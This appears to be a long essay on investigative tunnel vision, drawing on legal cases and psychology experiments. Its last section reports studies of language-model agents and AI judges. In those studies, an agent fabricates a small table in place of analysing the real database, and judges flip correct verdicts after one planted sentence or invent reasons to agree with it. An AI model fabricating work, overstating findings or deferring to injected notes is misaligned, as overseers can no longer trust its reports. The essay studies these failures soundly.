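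The experiments agree most clearly that people judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts a belief in guilt. A belief in innocence seems to have less effect. Marksteiner and colleagues (2010) found that police trainees who first thought a suspect guilty preferred incriminating to exonerating evidence, while those who first thought him innocent treated both alike. Ask and Granhag's investigators saw guilt under either theory. Together, these results suggest that police officers lean towards guilt and that an initial theory of guilt strengthens this tendency.

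The findings on order are less consistent. Wallace (2015) found that police officers who saw exculpatory evidence first ended up less sure of guilt, so the early evidence had more influence. Price and Dahl (2014) found that later evidence sometimes influenced students more. Order should not matter if the evidence is the same, but these findings offer little support for a rule that investigators must read the exculpatory evidence first, or last.

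Experience gives investigators limited protection against tunnel vision. In Fahsing and Ask's 2016 study, experienced English detectives thought of many more of the right hypotheses and inquiries than novices did, while experienced Norwegian detectives did no better than Norwegian novices. The English detectives had more specialised training, which may explain the difference between the countries. Ivar Fahsing's thesis, *The making of an expert detective*, concludes that expertise may help but that years of service alone do not predict good decisions. All the participants in its two experiments tended to assume that there had been a crime and that the suspect was guilty.

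In two studies, Fahsing and Ask told some participants that the police had arrested someone, expecting them to think of fewer alternatives, but the difference was not significant in either study. Lidén's team had found large effects when a suspect was apprehended, but they measured the tone of questions, while Fahsing and Ask counted hypotheses. The arrest also took up only one sentence in the 2016 case file, making it much less noticeable than an arrest would be to a real detective.

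Findings also conflict on the effect of the crime's seriousness. *Let's find the evidence* (Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers, 2010) reports three studies of which investigative steps people prefer. Participants' preference for incriminating evidence grew with the seriousness of the crime, but Barbara O'Brien found no such effect in one of her experiments.

An organisation's values may matter more. Rebelius had 104 experienced investigators read descriptions of police norms that emphasised either efficiency or thoroughness. Those who read about efficiency went through the evidence faster and less deeply, and were less open to a witness who appeared late in the case. They did not realise that the description had affected them. *Effects of Evidence Strength, Format, and Order on Police Judgments* (Cabell, 2022), which tested 75 police officers and 636 laypeople, found that a norm of thoroughness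 reduced biased judgements. The two studies were done in different countries and had similar results, which is more support than most findings here have.

The most recent large experiment, reported in *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026), gave 293 current and future German police officers a real Dutch case that had ended in a wrongful conviction. It tried two ways of improving their judgement by changing what they focused on, and neither had any effect. This suggests that a sentence or two of instruction is a weak tool for either producing or removing bias, though it doesn't mean that confirmation bias is imaginary.

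### Two presenters instead of one

The American lawyer Lon Fuller argued that people tend to decide too quickly that a new case is like a familiar one. He thought an adversarial hearing guards against this because hearing two sides argue makes the judge keep the question open for longer. The psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleague Allan Lind tested this idea in the early 1970s.

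*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972) reports an experiment in which students judged an assault case. Some had first read a series of similar cases that led them to expect the defendant to be in the wrong. Everyone then heard the same facts, either all from one person or from two people who each presented one side. When one person presented the facts, students with the expectation judged the defendant more harshly than students without it. The expectation made much less difference when two people presented them.

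This was fairly direct evidence in favour of opposition, because the facts were identical. But the experiment tested only how evidence was presented. The researchers had collected the evidence and made sure there was plenty for both sides. At Outreau and in Schiedam, much of the evidence for the defence was missing because nobody had looked for it.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker studied how investigators search for evidence. Law students investigated a case by buying facts one at a time, so further searching cost them money. Some worked for one of the two parties and others for the court. The researchers controlled how many of the facts favoured each party.

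Having a client made the students search harder when the early facts went against that client, but not in general. These students kept buying facts, whereas those who worked for the court, or whose client was winning, had less reason to. This continued search was missing in Schiedam after Kees B. confessed.

However, the losing side searched longer and chose which evidence to present. As a result, when most of the evidence favoured one party, the judge saw a more evenly balanced case than the facts supported.

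Mirjan Damaška, a comparative law scholar trained in Yugoslavia, objected in 1975 that the "inquisitorial" side of these comparisons resembled no court in Europe. The student judges of 1972 listened while one person read them the facts, whereas a French or German presiding judge questions the witnesses and can ask about anything that doesn't fit. A judge in an adversarial trial may have to wait for a lawyer to raise the point, and the lawyer may never do so.

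He was right about this, so the 1972 experiment compared two ways of presenting evidence to a passive listener, not the American system with the French one. But Damaška also saw a weakness in his active judge. To question witnesses well, a judge must study the file beforehand, and in doing so will form a theory and become more receptive to answers that fit it. Burgaud was a very active judge. A realistic experiment would have to let one person build a theory, choose the questions and judge the answers, and then compare the result with that of a contest, but Thibaut, Walker and Lind never ran one.

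### Taking a side

Taking a side against an opponent also affects how people judge evidence. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to one side of a dispute and gave everyone the same evidence. Those who had a side came to sincerely believe in it, and interpreted the facts and judged the strength of the evidence in its favour.

In an older experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a road accident. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge had awarded the plaintiff, and could earn a bonus for a good guess. When the students knew their side before reading the case, those playing plaintiffs guessed about $18,600 higher than those playing defendants. When they learned their side after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. Negotiations failed in 28% of the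 pairs who knew their side from the start and 6% of the others. Knowing their side seems to have changed how the students read the case, despite the bonus.

Professionals are also affected. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid more than a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. In what looks like another example of elasticity, the gap was wider on a psychopathy checklist, which requires a lot of judgement, than on a scale based mainly on facts such as age and past convictions.

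Even witnesses can take sides. Vidmar and Laird (1983) showed people a fight and then told them that either one of the parties or the court had called them to testify. Those called by a party described the fight in terms that favoured that party, although no lawyer had prepared them.

So Findley and Scott were right that the adversarial contest can worsen its participants' biases. This effect may explain why Leo McGuigan, who had prosecuted Morin, still believed the jailhouse informant years later. Such bias does less damage in a defence lawyer, who is supposed to argue one side and cannot send anyone to prison. Prosecutors are supposed to be fair as well as to win. The experiments suggest that doing both is about as hard as investigating *à charge et à décharge*, and that it gets harder once the case has begun.

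### What a judge gains and loses when both sides search

An invented example shows the gain. Suppose that a single fact would clear a suspect, such as a record of where he was that evening. An investigator who is sure of his guilt has a 20% chance of looking in the right place. A defence lawyer with money and access has a 60% chance. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

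1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, or 68%.

The lawyer's bias doesn't matter here, because even a lawyer who is wrong about everything else can find the record, and the judge can check it. But most of the benefit depends on the lawyer having the means to search properly. If the lawyer has no investigator and little time, and their chance of finding the record falls to 10%, the combined chance is only 28%.

The loss is easier to see when the court has to weigh many facts together. Suppose there are 100 facts to find, 75 of them against the suspect. A neutral investigator who collects 20 at random will find about 15 against him and 5 for him, and will correctly report a ratio of three to one. If two opponents search instead, the prosecutor also looks at 20 facts and presents the 15 that help the prosecution. The defence lawyer, who is losing, looks at 40 and presents the 10 that help the defence. The judge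 now hears 25 facts instead of 20, but the ratio is three to two, which understates the case against the suspect.

A judge who knows that each side has presented only its best evidence can allow for this, but only roughly, because the lawyers won't reveal how long they had to search for it. Opposing investigators may still be the better choice when guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Making a guilty person's case look closer than it is does some harm, but an innocent person can spend years in prison if nobody finds their alibi. The case for a neutral investigator is stronger in disputes where both kinds of error are equally bad.

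An opponent is also of limited use when the other side hides something. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in an experiment where one party knew a damaging fact. The adversarial procedure was better at revealing the fact when the opponent had a hint of what it was, but the inquisitorial one was better when the opponent had no hint. Kees B.'s lawyer did not know about the forensic scientists' doubts, so he could hardly ask about them.

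In the experiments on search, both sides started at the same time, but real defence lawyers start later than the state. Liebman and colleagues (2013), in *The Evidence of Things Not Seen*, doubt that an adversarial trial cures bias in the investigation, partly because the state alone controls the investigation's first stage. Witnesses may already have changed their minds by the time the defence reaches them, as Morin's lawyers found.

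## Techniques for reducing investigators' bias

Psychologists have demonstrated bias in investigators far more often than they have tested remedies. By January 2020, they had published about thirty papers on whole criminal cases, only six of which described or tested a remedy.

Barbara O'Brien's experiments, published in 2009, are among the most encouraging. She gave American students a mock police file on a fatal shooting, with ballistics reports and interviews with 22 witnesses. The early pages point to Bill Briggs, whom the victim had sacked months before. He had no alibi, and a shop assistant near the scene hesitantly identified him as a customer. Later pages show that the shooting probably happened an hour later than police had thought, which makes the assistant's evidence less relevant, and that the victim's nephew was a gambler who stood to inherit a fortune.

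O'Brien asked some students to name a suspect halfway through the case. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that practically all of them named the obvious one and still tended to suspect him after a stronger suspect had appeared. O'Brien also measured what students remembered, how they read ambiguous evidence and which inquiries they wanted next. The students who had named a suspect halfway through favoured evidence of his guilt.

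She then tried two remedies. After naming their suspect, some students had to explain how he could be innocent, and they were no more biased than students who had named nobody. Others had to name two more suspects, and they were as biased as those who had named only one.

The second remedy may have failed because a person can list two unlikely alternative suspects without questioning the case against the main suspect. It would also have been the wrong exercise for Outreau, where the investigators already had many suspects and needed to ask why three accusers might all name the same innocent person.

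O'Brien also tested whether making people answerable for their work would reduce bias. Earlier research suggested that people think more even-handedly if they know from the start that they will have to justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know, but that they look for reasons to defend the decision if they learn this only after making it. O'Brien told some participants that an interviewer would compare their methods with an expert's, but this had no effect. She thought they might not have felt answerable, or might not have known what good methods were.

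Other participants expected to argue for their conclusion before people who would rate their persuasiveness, and this made them more biased against Briggs. Prosecutors have the same expectation, with much more at stake.

### Weighing evidence against two scenarios

A suspect's fingerprints on the victim's front door prove almost nothing if he visited every week, because they fit his innocence as well as his guilt. A detective who is thinking only about his guilt will notice only that they fit it. *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen-and-paper tool* (Rassin, 2018) tested a way to make people consider both possibilities. Participants read about a case and formed an impression of the suspect's guilt. Some also learned of an alternative scenario, and some of these used pen and paper to weigh how well the same evidence supported each scenario.

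The tool reduced bias in that experiment, but Lenz and colleagues note that Niccolson and Rassin did not replicate the effect in 2024. The later study tested police officers and concerned confessions, which may be too persuasive for a scoring sheet to counteract. If so, the tool would have been least useful in a case like the Schiedam murder.

Two other paper-based tools each did better in a single study. In a 2008 study by Jones and colleagues, investigators who used a tool to review a closed murder case produced better reviews than colleagues without it. The researchers acknowledged that the tool might have worked simply by slowing people down. A checklist for evaluating evidence also seemed to reduce confirmation bias in a 2015 experiment by Haas and colleagues, but all the participants were students.

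### Hypothesis matrices

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a more elaborate version of the same idea. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA for intelligence analysts. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which sets out its eight steps, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence in a matrix and marks whether each item fits each explanation. After revising the matrix, the analyst tries to disprove the explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, reports how likely each explanation is, and notes what future evidence would change the conclusion.

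Here is a matrix for the invented warehouse fire, with two new pieces of evidence at the bottom:

| Evidence | Owner burned it for the insurance | Sacked employee took revenge | Wiring failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner was in debt | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The owner watched calmly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| There was petrol on the floor | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| A camera photographed the owner's car 40 km away ten minutes before the fire | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
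| **Number of conflicts** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two items made up much of the original case against the owner, but they fit every explanation, so they cannot help investigators choose one. The matrix also shows what to check next, such as whether the owner was driving the car in the photograph.

But a matrix can only compare evidence that somebody has collected. Nobody has investigated the employee, so the file could hardly contain anything that conflicts with his guilt, which is partly why his guilt seems to fit the evidence best.

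It also discards information about how strongly an item supports each explanation. Suppose that 60% of owners who burn down their own warehouses are in debt, compared with 20% of other owners. The debt then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the odds that the owner did it were 1 to 10 before considering the debt, they become 3 to 10, which raises the probability from 9% to 23%, but the matrix gives the debt no weight.

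Critics also point out that assessing evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing that some items depend on others. At Outreau, the statements of Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque would have filled three rows, each conflicting with a suspect's innocence. The matrix would have helped only if someone had added a column for the possibility that the accusers were repeating one another.

Trials of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been disappointing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with others from the same cohort who had not. Both groups estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses. Those who used ACH were marginally less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. However, correcting the estimates mathematically to obey the rules of probability,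 and then combining those of several analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) looked more closely at how the fifty analysts in the same experiment had worked. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and analysts who used it were less likely to consider base rates (how common each possibility was to begin with). In a separate experiment that year, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches British intelligence analysts and found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or order effects.

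Maegherman, Ask and colleagues' *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) was less informative. Participants favoured questions about exonerating information whether or not they used ACH, so there was no bias towards guilt for it to remove. Those who had to use ACH also failed to apply it properly. This was a flaw in the experiment, but also a practical weakness in the method, since busy detectives may not apply it properly either.

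Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may still be useful as a record, because a reviewer can quickly see from the matrix which explanations the team never considered. The police log in Schiedam did not help a reviewer see this.

Dutch police now use a related procedure, the Scenario Reconstruction Method, in which investigators reconstruct several versions of what happened before asking who did it, and then try to refute each one. Lenz and colleagues tested two parts of this method on German police, using a version of the Schiedam case. Some participants named the most likely suspect, while others outlined two scenarios. They then read new evidence that made it very unlikely the suspect could have reached the park in time. Some listed ways this evidence supported their first analysis, and others listed ways it contradicted that analysis.

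All four groups rated the innocent man's guilt between 42 and 45 out of 100. But participants who had worked on scenarios or looked for contradictions were more likely to propose next steps that would gather evidence about the event or test an assumption. That could matter more than the ratings, because investigators who test their assumptions may eventually find the culprit.

Both results call for caution. Two coders agreed on how to classify the proposed steps only a little over half the time, and most of the effects on those steps disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions. The case may also have failed to create the bias that the instructions were meant to remove. Of the 159 participants who clearly identified a suspect, more chose the boy who survived than the man the courts had wrongly convicted. The Schiedam police had also first suspected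 the boy.

In January 2026, Lenz and colleagues called for randomised trials of the whole Dutch method. Their own study was a short online exercise, so it cannot show what happens when a team uses the method for months on a real case.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

If people are poor at arguing against themselves, a colleague could do it for them. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates both. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that the usual comparison was with an expert's advice that nobody challenged. Schwenk's result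 therefore supports having a critic, but it does not show that an appointed critic is as good as a colleague who really disagrees.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared sincere dissent with an assigned devil's advocate in experiments published in 2001. She describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third argued for a high sum, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same arguments either way.

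Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly listed thoughts that supported their original view, while sincere dissent did more to prompt new lines of thought. In a second experiment, Nemeth's team counted and rated people's solutions to a problem. Sincere dissenters again had a better effect than devil's advocates, whether or not participants knew what the advocates really believed.

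People may feel less need to answer a colleague who is only playing a part. They may also believe they have considered the other side merely because somebody presented it. But the participants were students, and Nemeth's team measured thoughts and proposals, not whether anyone reached the right answer.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether groups of employees and managers (201 people in total) looked mainly for information that supported their preferred choice, a behaviour similar to tunnel vision. In some groups of three, all the members had made the same choice beforehand, while others had a dissenting member. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement prevented one-sided searching better than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

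None of these experiments concerned a police investigation, but they suggest one reason why the critics in Dutch investigations had only limited effects. They also raise a difficulty for the adversarial system, since a judge or prosecutor may discount a defence lawyer's arguments because the lawyer is paid to disagree. However, Nemeth's dissenters offered only arguments, whereas a lawyer may also find evidence, such as a record that proves an alibi, and doesn't need to seem sincere for it to be convincing.

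A police chief cannot order detectives to disagree sincerely, but can make it easier for those who already disagree to speak up. For example, detectives could write down their view of the case before a meeting, so that the chief knows who has doubts and can ask about them. This might have helped the members of the Schiedam team who kept their doubts to themselves.

### Changing what people see or who decides

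Warnings, counter-arguments and matrices are meant to change how people think about evidence they have already seen. Another approach is to withhold some evidence until they have recorded a judgement.

The best-developed version is linear sequential unmasking, which forensic scientists proposed in 2015. A fingerprint examiner who looks at a suspect's clear print and then at a smudge from the crime scene may start to see the suspect's features in the smudge. Under this procedure, the examiner studies the smudge and records its features, and how sure they are of them, before seeing the suspect's print. They can revise this record afterwards, but only within limits.

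In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the idea to other kinds of forensic decision. A laboratory decides when to show an examiner each piece of information based on how relevant and objective it is and how strongly it might bias them. The examiner would learn of a suspect's confession late, if at all. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the American forensic research centre CSAFE, presents a worksheet for doing this and notes that laboratories previously had little concrete guidance.

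The evidence for the method is mostly indirect. Experiments have shown that irrelevant facts can change what examiners conclude, so withholding those facts should prevent that error. A worksheet can help a laboratory adopt the method, but the laboratory can only find out whether its examiners then make fewer mistakes by giving them test samples with known answers, preferably mixed in with ordinary casework.

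Some direct evidence supports changing the decision-maker between stages of a case. Lidén's team found that Swedish judges were less inclined to convict defendants detained by a colleague than those they had detained themselves.

On balance, controlling what people see and who decides has a stronger record than using tools to change how people think. These tools worked in a few experiments, mostly on students, but the larger tests on police officers and the trials with intelligence analysts found little or no improvement in judgement. Withholding a confession from an examiner prevents it from swaying them, but a biased person given a matrix can still fill it in in a biased way. This conclusion rests partly on logic and laboratory work, and no trial described here compared the two approaches in real investigations.

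Withholding information also has drawbacks. Somebody must know the whole case to decide what to withhold, and that person can still have tunnel vision. An interviewer who knows little about a case may miss an important contradiction. No one can keep the lead investigator from knowing the theory of the case, since the lead investigator usually came up with it.

A team could divide the work so that the person with the theory does not ask all the questions. Burgaud supplied Daniel Legrand's name when he questioned Delplanque. An officer who had never heard of Legrand could have asked Delplanque who else was there, but could not have supplied the name.

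## How language models gather and weigh evidence

An AI system could be an interviewer of that kind, because it usually starts a case knowing only what somebody has shown it about the people involved. The systems discussed here are language models, which learn from large amounts of text. A language model becomes an agent when it can search, use tools and choose its next step. A model that reads a finished file is in much the same position as the appeal judges at Douai, while an agent is closer to Burgaud because it chooses what to look at next.

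### Police use so far

Police mostly use language models for paperwork. Some American departments have software that drafts reports from body-camera audio, which officers must then check. In Utah, an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. A person caught the error before anyone submitted the report. TechSpot describes these examples in *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which is mainly about the more serious allegation in its title.

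In May 2025, Derbyshire police in England approved Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as summarising information, provided officers did not enter operational or personal data. A senior detective in the force allegedly used it to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The police watchdog is investigating and has made no finding. Of these uses, asking for a justification would be the most likely to reinforce tunnel vision, because the person asking has already decided.

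In June 2026, *Politibetjent efterforskes* (Thomsen, 2026) reported that the same force was investigating an officer suspected of using AI to create evidence in several cases. TechSpot does not say whether this is the same person. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reports that forces in England and Wales were told in October to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that if an officer and a model go through many drafts of a statement, the number of drafts may suggest that police influenced the witness. Burgaud's dictated records raised a similar suspicion, although software can keep every draft.

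These officers used AI as an assistant, so the main evidence on how an AI investigator would behave comes from experiments. Most of these use puzzles, invented documents or software tasks, and only a few use legal material.

### Reading a fixed file

Researchers disagree about whether stronger language models are less prone to anchoring (Jhang, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, 2026). Huang and others compared eleven models in 2025 and found that larger models, and those that reason step by step before answering, anchored less. Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still anchored, even when told to ignore the anchor number.

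In the classic experiment, people see a roulette wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, asked six small, old models similar questions and calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. The higher number usually raised the average answer, but by very different amounts.

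Jhang's own experiment included current models. They estimated quantities after seeing a random number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

(ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor),

so 0 means that the anchor made no difference and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95. Since the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, its high estimates were typically 2.25^0.95, or more than twice, its low ones. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low scores.

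This is less reassuring than it looks, because a preliminary check showed that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions and so didn't need the anchor. In a criminal case, a model has no such answer to recall. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which confident models resisted anchors even when their own answers were wrong, while unsure models followed them even when their original answers had been accurate. That could explain some of the disagreement about stronger models. It also matters for investigations, because an investigator ought to be unsure for most of a case.

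A sentencing experiment gives some support to this worry. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on a shoplifting case. Its average sentence changed with the total of two dice mentioned just before the facts. Experienced legal professionals were influenced in much the same way in a 2006 experiment. Jev had answered each of nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts, so avoiding intuitive mistakes in puzzles did not protect it from anchoring on an irrelevant number. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no family of models in which the reasoning version was less biased than its plainer counterpart. On most of the tasks in that study, the models erred in the opposite direction from humans, but anchoring was an exception.

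Language models' early impressions can also be hard to shift, as *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found when models played jurors in mostly American criminal cases. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on logic problems in which new information changed the right answer. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time, and GPT-5-mini only 2%. But on another type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer only 5% of the time, so one test isn't enough to judge how readily a model revises its answers.

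Instructions to avoid bias have mixed results, as they do with people. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three older models and found that presentation order decided 30% to 66% of their choices in one set of comparisons. Telling the models to avoid bias greatly reduced their preference for the first option in opinion surveys, but lowered their accuracy on judgement tasks, including anchoring tasks, by 4.4 percentage points.

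A reader of a file also has to notice what is missing from it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that checked whether documents were still current. When the models were also given an incomplete record, they missed problems they had caught from the documents alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the four models caught most of these problems again, but their false alarms also returned. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, without weighing one against the other.

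### Looking for evidence against a theory

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to rise. Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" might test 8-10-12 and hear "yes", but that triple fits both rules. Testing 3-7-20 would also get a "yes", which would show that the theory was too narrow. Only six people got the rule right at the first attempt. For every triple that fitted their theory, they had proposed 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 among the others.

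Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models similar puzzles with up to 45 tests each. They tested eight models in eleven set-ups, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All eleven set-ups preferred tests that fitted their current guess, and those that tried more contradictory tests tended to find the rule more often. Success rates without special instructions ranged from 6% to 73%.

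Two techniques designed for people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. The first was an instruction to pick a property of the model's last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second was an instruction to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. In the other five set-ups, the first technique raised the average from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

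The researchers then retrained some models on answers produced with the first technique. One small model also became better at correcting itself in mathematics, solving 60% of a set of competition problems within six attempts, up from 33%. Retraining a detective's habits this thoroughly would be much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer in this experiment, is now well behind the leading models.

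The puzzle is also easier than an investigation because its answers are always true. Burgaud came closest to a test of this kind when he read Badaoui an account of a murder that the younger Legrand had invented. An investigator who wanted to test her deliberately could have asked about other events known not to have happened, although inventing accusations against real people would be dangerous.

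### Choosing what to look at next

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 small collections of invented documents and let ten models search them. One question was who had directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contained a document supporting the wrong name, one supporting the right name and an irrelevant one. The researchers changed only the order of the two documents that supported a name.

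Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Missing answers made the tenth model's result unreliable. When the models instead received all the relevant documents in full, order detectably affected only one of the ten.

Part of this gap probably arose because the agents had only three actions, enough for one search and two documents. In the symposium example, three documents supported the right name and two the wrong one, so an agent that had read one of each had no good reason to prefer either. Its best answer was that the sources conflicted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to choose in about two-thirds of its trials. But an investigator with a hundred open cases also has to stop reading at some point, and these agents often settled a tie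 in favour of whatever came first.

Past work could also keep an agent on the wrong track. Some agents started with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere, and others with a record of ten irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive approach 23.5% of the time after the dead-end searches, 87% of the time after the irrelevant ones, and every time when it started with neither. In seven other models, the dead-end searches reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points more than the irrelevant ones did.

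Describing the work in the record as the agent's own or as somebody else's made no detectable difference. Swedish judges, by contrast, were more inclined to convict defendants they had detained themselves. An AI agent may not favor its own earlier work, but replacing it with a fresh copy will not help much if the copy inherits the old notes, as Lacombe inherited Burgaud's.

Xiao and Yu also had the user suggest a wrong answer and add, "but I'm not sure — can you check?" This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models with usable results. The other three, all Claude models, showed no detectable loss. GPT-5.6 Luna found the opposing evidence much less often, perhaps because it put the suggested name into its searches. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the opposing evidence, but it still gave the wrong name in up to 45% of those trials.

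Telling models to look for evidence against the leading theory therefore had uneven effects. It raised accuracy by 30 points in one model that had already been opening the evidence, but MiniMax opened more of the evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that hints made agents investigate more, but did not consistently improve their decisions when the decisive evidence contradicted first appearances.

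### Deciding that a case is solved

The experiment closest to a real inquiry uses official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects, along with computer server failures. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave each agent a short brief, a few opening facts and a list of items with neutral titles. The agent could ask for up to twelve items at a time over fifteen rounds. It then had to close the case with a conclusion or leave it open and explain what was missing.

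Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the test cases. But 91% of its answers presented something as established that the evidence only suggested, and it closed 17 of the 41 cases in which the official investigators had not determined the cause. In one of these, a small aircraft hit trees after take-off. A later engine test found a weak cylinder, but nobody supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. Gemini closed the case even though it wrote that it could not determine the precise mechanical reason.

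The researchers also removed the evidence a conclusion depended on. Gemini closed these cases only 7 percentage points less often than cases missing the same number of other items. After training on examples of careful investigations, a much smaller model closed them 26 points less often, and the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%. The overstatement figures are less certain than the count of closed cases, because the AI model that judged overstatement also wrote the training examples. Still, it seems that developers can teach restraint separately from finding causes.

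Lesigne made the same kind of overstatement when he called the network "avéré" (established) in his letter. It is easier for an accident investigator to write "cause undetermined" than for a prosecutor to tell the public that nobody knows who hurt a child. But Gemini overstated its findings even though an AI agent doesn't have to face the public.

### One false note

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check whether another has done its work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on five sets of software and web-search tasks. Each judge received a complete record of the other system's work and could run programs, query databases and open files to check the result. Each judged every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

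They then repeated this with one added sentence, which falsely stated that an expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The sentence led all four judges to reverse some of their correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, and 40% of them in the worst case. Even a remark by someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

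In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge found all 200 records and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, the judge ran similar checks and wrote that the database strongly indicated success, but still failed the work because it deferred to the expert.

Some deference to an expert is reasonable, but not this much. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Suppose that experts reach the right verdict four times out of five, whatever the truth is. A contrary opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and the odds become

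99 × 1/4 ≈ 25,

or 25 to 1, which is still a probability of about 96%. Only an expert who was wrong no more than once in a hundred times could bring the judge down to even odds.

Brown and colleagues had three language models, one of which was also among the four judges, sort the mistakes into three types. In the first, over-trust, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, but then gave the verdict in the note, which was a single sentence from a stranger. Over-trust accounted for about 70% of the harmful changes in the two Claude judges. The appeal prosecutor in the Schiedam case did something similar when she listed the weaknesses in the evidence against Kees B. and then asked the court to convict him, although a grave crime and a confession gave her more reason to do so than the note gave the AI judge.

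In the second type, hallucination, the judge made up a reason to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then failed the work by supposing that some other folder was the real one. The nearest parallel at Outreau is in Lesigne's submissions, which cited a barber as saying that Alain Marécaux had tried to change his appearance, when the barber had said nearly the opposite. But Lesigne distorted an actual statement, while AI judges sometimes invented the problem altogether.

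The third type was under-investigation, in which the judge stopped at the first sign that the note was right. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of twelve employees and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge took 30 steps, found the made-up table and scored the work 25 out of 100. Given a note that the work was complete, it took 11 steps, never looked at the real table and gave a score of 95. The Schiedam police also investigated almost nobody else once Kees B. had confessed.

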